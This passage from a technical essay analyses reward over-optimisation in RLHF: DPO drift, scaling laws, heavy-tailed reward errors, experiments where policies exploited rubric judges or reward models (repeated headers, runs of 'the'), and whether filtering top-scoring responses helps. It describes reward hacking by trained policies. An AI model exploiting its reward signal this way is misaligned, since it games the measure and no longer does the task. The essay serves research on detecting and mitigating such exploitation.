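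DPO over-optimises for a different reason than PPO. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the DPO loss leaves the rest largely unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever those two responses are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, or by putting nearly all its probability on the unrated third response and splitting the remainder equally between the first two.

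A filter on high scores would not prevent that, because this form of DPO trains on fixed data and no reward model scores the responses that the policy drifts towards. The filter could only help earlier, when a developer uses a reward model to build the preference pairs.

### Newer models and larger experiments

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the others. The best that any policy can do is therefore to pick the top response among those it has information about, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only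 as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Combined with a limit $K$ on KL divergence, this bounds the average gain:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this bound.

The smaller of the two budgets sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation cannot raise that limit and can only expose more of the proxy's errors. Extra data also has diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

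The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score across ten data sizes, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the larger proxies, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was clearer.

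The fit is good from 600 comparisons onward, which leaves little room for a threshold at 2,000 like the one Gao and colleagues saw. Modern base models may need less data to start improving. But Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies with reinforcement learning; they only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy. Their law also describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. Gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, and all four had a longer tail below the mean than above it.

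Two other experiments from 2026 did train policies. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a judge model checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, one criterion at a time. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate benchmark, where GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses. The stronger judge supplied the gold score.

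For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the two scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The decline on science questions was much steeper, and smaller models showed the same pattern:

| Model size | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
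|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, can also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but would not fall while the other curve rose. Its errors could still produce a false decline if they changed with the policy. However, the decline appears to be real, because late in training the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

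The second experiment used judges that compare two responses and write a verdict instead of giving a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with an online version of DPO, in which a judge picks the better of two newly generated responses at each step. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories. Policies trained with larger judges generally received better ratings from the gold model, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

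A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train. One judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that answered directly, but trained worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. The direct-answer judges' advantage may be partly due to the gold model, which also answered directly. When a different judge compared outputs from two of those settings, it preferred the direct-answer policies in only 42 of 80 cases.

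These runs also complicate Gao's finding on policy size. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. The results don't directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared KL divergence at the peak rather than training steps. Still, a developer can't assume that a stopping point safe for a small policy will be safe for a large one.

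Weaker regularisation generally helped within the range that Raychev and colleagues tested, although one intermediate setting did slightly better than the next weaker one. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. Stopping too early or penalising drift too heavily can therefore produce a poor policy, as over-optimisation can.

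### From average quality to individual responses

True reward does not always rise and then fall when an imperfect reward model is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every response by the same constant, it still ranks them perfectly, so more optimisation does no harm. Optimisation does harm only if the reward model's errors favour particular kinds of response.

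Even when the hump appears, it describes an average over many responses and doesn't show which of them are bad. Suppose that early in training three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores them correctly. Later, the policy learns to pad everything it writes. The true rewards drop to 0, 1 and 2, but the scores rise to 4, 5 and 6. This is over-optimisation, because the average score has risen from 2 to 5 while the average true reward has fallen from 2 to 1. But the highest-scoring response is still the best of the three, so removing it would lower the average true reward further, to 0.5.

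The rubric experiment looks more like this case than one where a few responses are wildly overrated. By the end, every science response from the 8-billion-parameter model reached the length limit. On the medical training prompts, the model's average reward over steps 400 to 600 was 98%. Since a rubric score cannot exceed 100%, no response could score more than two percentage points above that average. A pooled threshold at $k=2$ would therefore remove nothing unless the standard deviation was below one percentage point.

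Human comparisons support the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from their original model, and on 67% of pairs from policies already trained with RLHF. Its accuracy fell as responses improved but stayed above chance. The 67% covers all pairs, however, and accuracy could be quite different for the few responses with extreme scores.

Gao and colleagues print one example that shows how irregular individual cases are. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples the winner was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. An answer about a bore hole, with a gold score of 0.27, won at 3,000 and 10,000 samples. At 30,000 the winner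 was an answer about a pothole, with the highest proxy score of all and also the highest gold score, 0.55. A filter that removed the top answer would have removed the one that the gold model liked best. (Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model was wrong too.)

The best-of-n curves do support a narrower claim, that expected quality falls somewhere near the top of the score range. Best-of-n always samples from the same policy, so if a higher score never meant lower expected quality on any prompt, picking the top of a larger sample could not produce the decline in average quality that Gao and colleagues measured. But expected quality may fall only at very rare scores. With the illustrative constants above, the decline starts at about 1,400 samples, whereas a rule with $k=3$ would already remove about one in 740 normally distributed scores. The response chosen from 60,000 samples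 would be worse on average than the one chosen from 1,400, but still more than one standard deviation better than a typical response.

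## When a very high score predicts a bad response

The removal rule assumes that, beyond some point, a higher score means a worse response. Write $S$ for a response's proxy reward and $T$ for its true reward, and let

$$q(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,T \mid S = s\,]$$

be the average true reward of responses that score exactly $s$. If $q$ keeps rising, the top scorer is always the best bet and removing it is a mistake. The rule needs $q$ to fall above some score.

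How far $q$ must fall for filtering to help depends on how the developer uses the remaining responses. In best-of-n, removing the top response helps if it is worse on average than the runner-up that replaces it. Filtering raises the average true reward of the whole pool only if the removed responses are worse than the average response, which is a stricter condition. Whether either condition holds depends on the reward model's error, $\varepsilon = S - T$.

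### Independent normal errors

Suppose that true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Define

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The quantity $T - bS$ has zero covariance with $S$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so $T - bS$ averages zero at every score. Therefore $q(s) = bs$, a straight line with a positive slope.

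The essay *How much do you believe your results?* works through this model using medical trials, where a treatment's measured benefit is its true benefit plus noise. If the noise has the same spread as the true benefits, a result of 4 implies an expected benefit of 2. If the noise has three times the spread, the expected benefit is only 0.4. High results overstate the true benefit on average, but the treatment with the highest result still has the highest expected benefit.

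In this model, removing the highest-scoring responses therefore always lowers quality. If the true reward and the scoring error have equal spreads, a response that scores three standard deviations above the mean has an expected true reward 2.1 standard deviations above average. A rule with $k=3$ discards that response and every response expected to be better.

When true reward and the score's error have equal spreads, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.71 overall but only 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation among top scorers tends to zero, very slowly, as selection becomes stricter. Expected true reward still rises with the score, so a weak correlation among the top-scoring responses is not in itself a reason to remove them.

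El-Mhamdi and Hoang also solve a borderline case, in which the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Above a score of 1, $q$ is flat, so removing high-scoring responses neither helps nor harms on average. Errors with heavier tails than the exponential can make $q$ fall as the score rises.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually means that both are fairly large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $s$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-as}$ with $a > 0$. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is still normal, a very high score usually comes from a very large error.

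*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a formal version of this under three assumptions: error and true reward are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the tail of true reward is lighter by more than a linear factor. Then, as the threshold $t$ rises, the average true reward of responses scoring above $t$ returns to the average for all responses. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, although the selection only fails to help and does no damage.

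They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. For every error distribution except the Lévy, which has infinite variance, true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and true reward. With normal errors, the selected response kept improving as $n$ grew. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, it improved at first, then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 samples. In the sixth, they estimated that the decline began near 100,000 samples. With Lévy errors, selection never helped noticeably.

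El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a much stricter limit for thick-tailed errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true reward, they warn against selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. This limit is about half of all responses at $\rho = 0.9$ and 14% at $\rho = 0.99$. It is a poor guide to $k$ because it concerns the correlation among the selected responses, which can vanish well before average quality falls.

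Even heavy-tailed errors give only limited support for filtering out high scores if the errors are independent of true reward. A response with higher true reward needs less error to pass a threshold, so the responses above the threshold are, on average, at least as good as the whole pool. Removing them may improve best-of-n, but it cannot raise the pool's average true reward.

This limit does not hold when error and true reward are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case where the worst responses have the largest errors. In one version, true reward averages 1 overall but only about 0.0025 among responses that score above 20. True reward also falls faster in their example when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse.

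A fall in $q$ may also be temporary. In one example from the essay on medical trials, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. Expected benefit peaks at 0.64 near a result of 2.5, drops to 0.52 near 4.5, then rises again because even the noisy trials carry some information, passing its earlier peak at about 6.4. A rule with $k=3$ would remove results above about 7.3, which are the ones with the highest expected benefit. If the noise level instead follows a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, expected benefit peaks at a result of 2.8 and never recovers.

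### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty is supposed to stop a policy from moving towards extreme scores, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it cannot always do this. For any heavy-tailed score distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $g/t$. This adds at least about $g$ to the average score. If $P(S>t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is roughly

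$$\frac{g}{t}\,\log\frac{g/t}{P(S>t)}.$$

Suppose that $P(S>t) = t^{-3}$ and the policy raises the average score by $g = 10$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives 1% of its responses extreme scores, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. At $t$ = 1 million, only one response in 100,000 has to be extreme for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. The policy then barely differs from the reference policy, so its average true reward barely differs either, provided that true reward is light-tailed. With standard normal scores, the change at $t = 1{,}000$ would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

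The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, which may still improve true reward. They deliberately produced the failure by using PPO to train Pythia 1B, a small language model. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and created the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive KL penalty steered the divergence towards a fixed target. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the responses became long runs of "the".

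Bounding the reward prevents this failure, but the removal rule provides a bound only if its threshold is fixed. A bound has a drawback if true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop responding to very large gains and losses if its reward were bounded.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

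Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they analysed reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.02. A stronger search might have found higher scores.

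These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward. They illustrate this with a standard normal true reward and a reward model that is exact except when true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses. Expected true reward falls from 0.87 at a score of 2 to 0.29 at a score of 4, without any heavy tail. At extreme scores it tends to 1, not to zero as they state, because the better responses in the noisy group still score higher.

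Reward scores that are light-tailed before training can become heavy-tailed later. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail, and the rating from a second reward model rose and then fell. Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which more strongly penalises making rare responses much more common, reduced the tail and prevented the decline. The reward model scored responses without the prompt, which made the attack easier than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

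Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They recommend trusting top scores on light-tailed prompts and being cautious on heavy-tailed ones. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses crowd near the maximum. In their model, with tail index $\kappa$, the highest possible score is $\sqrt{1+2\kappa}/\kappa$ standard deviations above the mean. This is less than 2 when $\kappa$ is above 0.81, so a rule that removes scores more than $k=2$ standard deviations above the mean would remove nothing on the prompts where they advise the most caution. They warn that their tail estimates are noisy below 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores have several peaks.

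### A small group of exploited responses

Exploited responses need not come from the same distribution as ordinary errors. Suppose that 99.9% of responses are ordinary, with scores following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. The other 0.1% exploit the reward model and score $N(4,1)$. If $p$ is the share of exploited responses, $\delta$ their average score and $\Phi$ the standard normal cumulative distribution, the share of exploits above a cutoff $c$ is

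$$\frac{p\,[1-\Phi(c-\delta)]}{p\,[1-\Phi(c-\delta)] + (1-p)\,[1-\Phi(c)]}.$$

To compare true rewards, we assume that an ordinary response with score $s$ has an expected true reward of $s/2$, as in the normal model with equal spreads, and that every exploited response has a true reward of −1.

| Scores removed | Share of all responses | Exploits among those removed | Share of exploits caught | Average true reward of those removed |
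|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 98% | 1.10 |
| Above 3 | 0.22% | 38% | 84% | 0.63 |
| Above 4 | 0.05% | 94% | 50% | −0.81 |

Removing every response that scores above 2 catches nearly all the exploits but does harm, because 96% of the discarded responses are ordinary ones that are among the best available. A cutoff of 4 does good, even though it catches only half of the exploits, because it discards almost nothing else.

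Expected true reward rises to a peak of 1.37 at a score of about 3.0, then drops below zero at about 3.9. The best cutoff for picking the top-scoring remaining response from a very large sample is therefore near 3, since that response will score just below the cutoff. The best cutoff for raising the pool's average true reward is near 3.9. The best cutoff also depends on how bad exploited responses are. If their true reward were −10, the second cutoff would fall to about 3.3.

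The best $k$ also depends on how common exploits are and how far out they score. A simple way to see this is to find the score at which a response is equally likely to be ordinary or exploited:

$$s^* = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Dividing the distance of $s^*$ from the mean by the standard deviation of all scores, exploits included, gives the corresponding $k$.

| Share of exploits | Their average score | Score where half are exploits | Corresponding $k$ | Share of exploits caught |
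|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 61% |
| 1% | 4 | 3.15 | 2.89 | 80% |
| 10% | 4 | 2.55 | 1.38 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4.15 | 4.07 | 97% |

Rarer exploits require a higher $k$, because ordinary responses outnumber them up to higher scores. No cutoff works well when exploits score only 2 on average, but a $k$ of about 4 separates them almost completely from ordinary responses when they average 6. If an exploit made up 10% of responses, as it could during training, a rule with $k=3$ would catch only 14% of those exploits.

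An exploit can also have the highest score without being an outlier. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two are ordinary, each with a probability of 49%, and their true rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. The third is an exploit with a probability of 2% and a true reward of 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true reward, but the exploit still gets the highest score. That score is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule with $k=2$ would not remove the exploit, even though expected true reward falls at the highest score, as the rule requires.

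### Why the score distribution is not enough

One might hope to choose between these models by plotting a reward model's scores, but very different errors can produce the same plot. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal model to errors that have a covariance $c$ with true reward, which changes the slope of $q$ to

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + c}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 2c}.$$

If true reward varies more than the error, the slope of expected true reward against score is positive. Otherwise, it can be negative. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance $c$ between true reward and error is 0. Scores then follow a normal distribution with variance 2, and the slope is 0.5. If the error variance is instead 4 and $c = -1.5$, scores follow the same distribution, but the slope is −0.25.

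Human comparisons would soon expose the second reward model, because it usually prefers the worse response. A failure confined to the highest scores is harder to notice. Suppose scores are distributed exactly as $N(0,1)$ and equal true reward up to 2.5, but every response scoring above 2.5 has a true reward of −1. This reward model is exactly right on 99.4% of responses, and its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true reward. The distribution of scores doesn't reveal the failure either, because it is still normal.

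The opposite mistake is also possible, since a plot may look heavy-tailed only because of the scale of the scores. Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs, which doesn't change how the responses rank. Even cubing standard normal scores, which also preserves the ranking, raises the share above three standard deviations from 0.13% to 1.2%, so the rule would remove about nine times as many responses.

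A developer therefore needs evidence about true reward on both sides of the proposed threshold to justify the rule, and that evidence must come from the policy that will supply the responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of the top of the score range, which requires labelled outcomes for this reason. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) likewise uses pairs of proxy and true rewards to find the point where stronger selection starts to do harm.

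Khalaf and colleagues also argue that, under best-of-n, average true reward has at most one such turning point. That would make the search easier, but it isn't true of every reward model. If $q$ falls and then recovers at much rarer scores, average true reward under best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as $n$ grows. So finding one bad band of scores doesn't justify removing every response that scores above it.

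Evidence about the highest-scoring responses is hard to collect because they are rare. In the mixture with 0.1% exploits, a developer would have to generate and score about 46,000 responses to find 100 that score above 3. People would then have to judge those 100, along with a comparison group from just below the threshold.

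## How reliable reward models are at the top of their range

Two studies have compared reward-model scores with true reward, measured as correctness on tasks where a program can check the answer. They seem to disagree about the highest scores. One found that scores are most reliable at the top and bottom of the range, which is an argument against removing the highest-scoring answers. The other found that the top-ranked answers are sometimes worse than average.

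### Scores that are most reliable at the extremes

While developing PF-PPO, a version of PPO that filters responses by their reward rank, Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable reward scores are across their range. A fine-tuned policy wrote ten programs for each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, and a reward model trained in the usual way scored them. The team grouped programs with similar scores, calculated the share of each group that passed the problems' test cases, and repeated the process ten times. They called scores reliable where this pass rate stayed about the same across repetitions. It varied least at low scores and at high ones (such as those above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1), and most in the middle. Two more sets of programming problems and two of school mathematics showed the same pattern.

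Their explanation is that some answers are easy to judge because they match a known solution or contain an obvious mistake, while an unfamiliar approach is hard to judge. Part of the pattern is statistical, though, because a pass rate near 0 or 100% varies less between samples than one near 50%. For a group of 50 programs, the standard error is 7 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 3 points at 95%. A group of programs that failed every time would also count as perfectly reliable, so a steady pass rate need not be high.

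The groups mix programs for different problems, so a high score may reflect an easy problem rather than a good program. Suppose that on an easy problem, programs scoring 0.7 always pass and those scoring 0.9 pass 80% of the time. On a hard problem, programs scoring 0.1 pass 40% of the time and those scoring 0.3 pass 20% of the time. On each problem the higher-scoring programs pass less often, yet the correlation between score and pass rate across the four pairs of values is 0.8.

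To choose a filter, Zhang and colleagues calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in pass rates that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. They then trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with each filter. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval, on MBPP, another set of Python problems, and on 160 LeetCode contest problems.

| Responses used for training | $R^2$ before training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
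|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Only the highest-scoring | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Half the highest-scoring, half random others | 0.922 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Half the highest-scoring, half the lowest-scoring | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

The last two filters both did better than training on everything, even though they make the top response half of the training data. They should have hurt performance if the highest scores mostly came from reward-model errors. Training on the top response alone did badly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of bad examples to learn from. They also tried filters with fixed score thresholds, and those that kept the top responses together with random or low-scoring ones again beat unfiltered training on HumanEval, by about one point. None of their filters dropped the top responses and kept the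 rest, so the experiments are only indirect evidence against the removal rule.

The gains are small. The 2.7-percentage-point gain on HumanEval amounts to four or five problems. The table shows each method's best result from five training epochs. When the team trained a single model on eight kinds of task, the filter improved accuracy over ordinary PPO by 2.3 points on logic and 1.7 on instruction following, but made no real difference on code or science.

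Some of the filter's benefit may also be unrelated to unreliable scores. On a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the filter raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with a program that checked the final answer, where there is little reward error to avoid. The baseline in both comparisons was PPO with one response per prompt, so the filtered runs also had the advantage of sampling several responses per prompt.

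The $R^2$ values are weak evidence of how reliable the top scores are, because $R^2$ depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose that scores of −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, and that true quality equals the score plus noise with a variance of 1/3. The scores are then equally accurate throughout, but $R^2$ is 0.67 for all responses, 0.75 without the middle ones and zero for the top ones alone. The low $R^2$ for the top responses and the high $R^2$ for the two extremes therefore don't show whether the top scores are reliable.

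Zhang and colleagues show a wrong program that received a high score. The task was to write a fraction as a decimal, with any repeating digits in parentheses. The program mixes two correct methods and misplaces the decimal point, so for 1/3 it returns 0(.3) instead of 0.(3). They say even GPT-4 can hardly spot the mistake. A correct program for the same task received a low score, and they point out that it is harder to read because it packs several steps into one line.

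### Top-ranked programs that are worse than average

*Whether or Where?* ranks responses only against others to the same prompt, which avoids mixing easy and hard problems. Its main data come from PPE, a public collection for evaluating reward models, with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. The tasks are mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. The researchers tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for 65 combinations in total.

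For each combination they calculated the tail excess, the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. A positive value means that removing the top four would make the remaining pool worse on average. It was negative in only six combinations, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best $n$ for best-of-$n$ | Loss at $n=32$ (percentage points) |
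|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Rank accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks correct programs above incorrect ones, and guessing would give 50%. Four of the six models scored below that, so their errors were not confined to the top of the reward range. With those four, a program picked at random was better on average than the one chosen by best-of-32. Removing a few outliers would leave a ranking that still favours worse programs. Eurus comes closest to the case the removal rule is meant for, because choosing the higher-scoring of two programs helped and only stronger selection did harm.

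Rank accuracy was almost as good as tail excess at predicting where limiting $n$ would help. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, tail excess scored 0.98 and rank accuracy 0.97. An ordinary accuracy test on the right task would therefore have revealed most of these failures. Size did not prevent them, since one of the six reward models has 340 billion parameters.

The wrong programs among the top four resembled the high-scoring fraction program. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, were slightly more likely to have valid syntax and a description of the function, and came with more explanation around the code. They also contained fewer examples and checks.

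In a second experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and examined the top 1% by reward score. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% lie at least 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule with $k=2$ would remove them. These answers were correct more often than average, by 5 percentage points with the reward model Tulu-3 8B and by 8 points with Skywork Qwen3-4B, so removing them would have lowered the share of correct answers in the pool.

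The researchers then changed the input to these two reward models. The top 1% became worse than average, by 3 points, only when Tulu-3 was given the answer without the question and formatted as a user's message. When the researchers kept the normal conversation format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the top 1% were again 5 points better than average. The unfamiliar format may therefore have done more harm than the missing question.

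Neither study provides much evidence about the scores that a stricter rule would remove. The top four of 32 responses are the top 12.5%, which for normally distributed scores begins only 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. If scores were normally distributed, a rule with $k=3$ would remove about two of the 1,640 programs in one round of Zhang and colleagues' HumanEval test. A bound in *Whether or Where?* implies that a fault confined to that top fraction of scores could change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 4 percentage points, even if it made every correct answer there wrong.

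### Task, training stage and sampling policy

The type of task alone can't explain why the two studies differ. Zhang and colleagues found that high scores were reliable on Python problems, including MBPP, and seven of the 13 reward models in *Whether or Where?* had no negative tail excess on MBPP+. Code does seem riskier than the other four tasks, where none of the 13 models had a negative tail excess.

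The policy that writes the responses seems to matter more. On MBPP+, the tail excess for the Eurus reward model was +13.0 percentage points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five negative results also changed sign between policies, so even a rule tuned to a particular reward model and task could help with one policy and hurt with another.

Zhang and colleagues may have got better results because they trained their reward model on pairs of programs written by their own starting policy. The 13 reward models in the other study are general-purpose and scored programs written by unrelated policies. A reward model may judge the best programs more accurately when it has learned from similar ones. Nobody has tested this by changing only the reward model's training data, and the two studies also differ in whether they compare responses across prompts.

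Zhang and colleagues, in the only study to measure the effect of training stage, found that it made little difference. For unfiltered responses, $R^2$ was 0.886 before RLHF, 0.907 midway through and 0.876 at the end. These figures pool different problems, however, so $R^2$ could still have declined within each problem. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found their reward model less accurate on responses from trained policies. *Whether or Where?* used only fixed policies, so it provides no evidence on the effect of training stage.

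### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

The removal rule uses only the reward score, which the reward model calculates from an internal vector that represents the prompt and response. Two responses can have the same score but very different vectors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses these vectors to look for responses that exploit the reward model.

The method needs a specially trained reward model, called InfoRM. In ordinary training, the vector can carry any detail of the text, including its length. InfoRM's training adds a penalty for information that doesn't help predict which response people preferred. If $X$ is the text, $V$ the vector and $Y$ the human choice, training tries to maximise

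$$I(V;Y) - \beta\, I(X;V \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training discourages irrelevant detail.

The researchers then measure how far the vector $v$ of a new response lies from those of the reference policy's responses, which have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

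$$D(v) = \sqrt{(v-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-m)},$$

which counts a given difference as larger in directions where the reference responses vary little. With only one dimension, it is the size of the z-score. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. This gives a cut-off that only 1% of reference responses would exceed. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's responses beyond that cut-off.

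An example shows how this differs from a score filter. Suppose the vector has two independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference responses, and the score is simply the first value. The 1% cut-off is a distance of 3.03. A response at (0.5, 5) scores only half a standard deviation above the mean, but the method flags it because its distance is 5.02. A score rule with $k=2$ would reject a response at (2.5, 0), but its distance is only 2.5, so the method does not flag it.

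The method can therefore catch an exploited response with an ordinary score and spare an excellent one with a high score, unless that score is too high. If the score is a linear function of the vector, a response that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean must have a distance of at least $z$. The method then flags every score more than 3.03 standard deviations above the mean in two dimensions, or 4.82 in ten, however good the response. This relation is not exact for InfoRM, which uses a small neural network to turn the vector into a score. Distance also doesn't show whether a response is unusually good or unusually bad, so an excellent response unlike anything from the reference policy would look as suspicious as an exploit.

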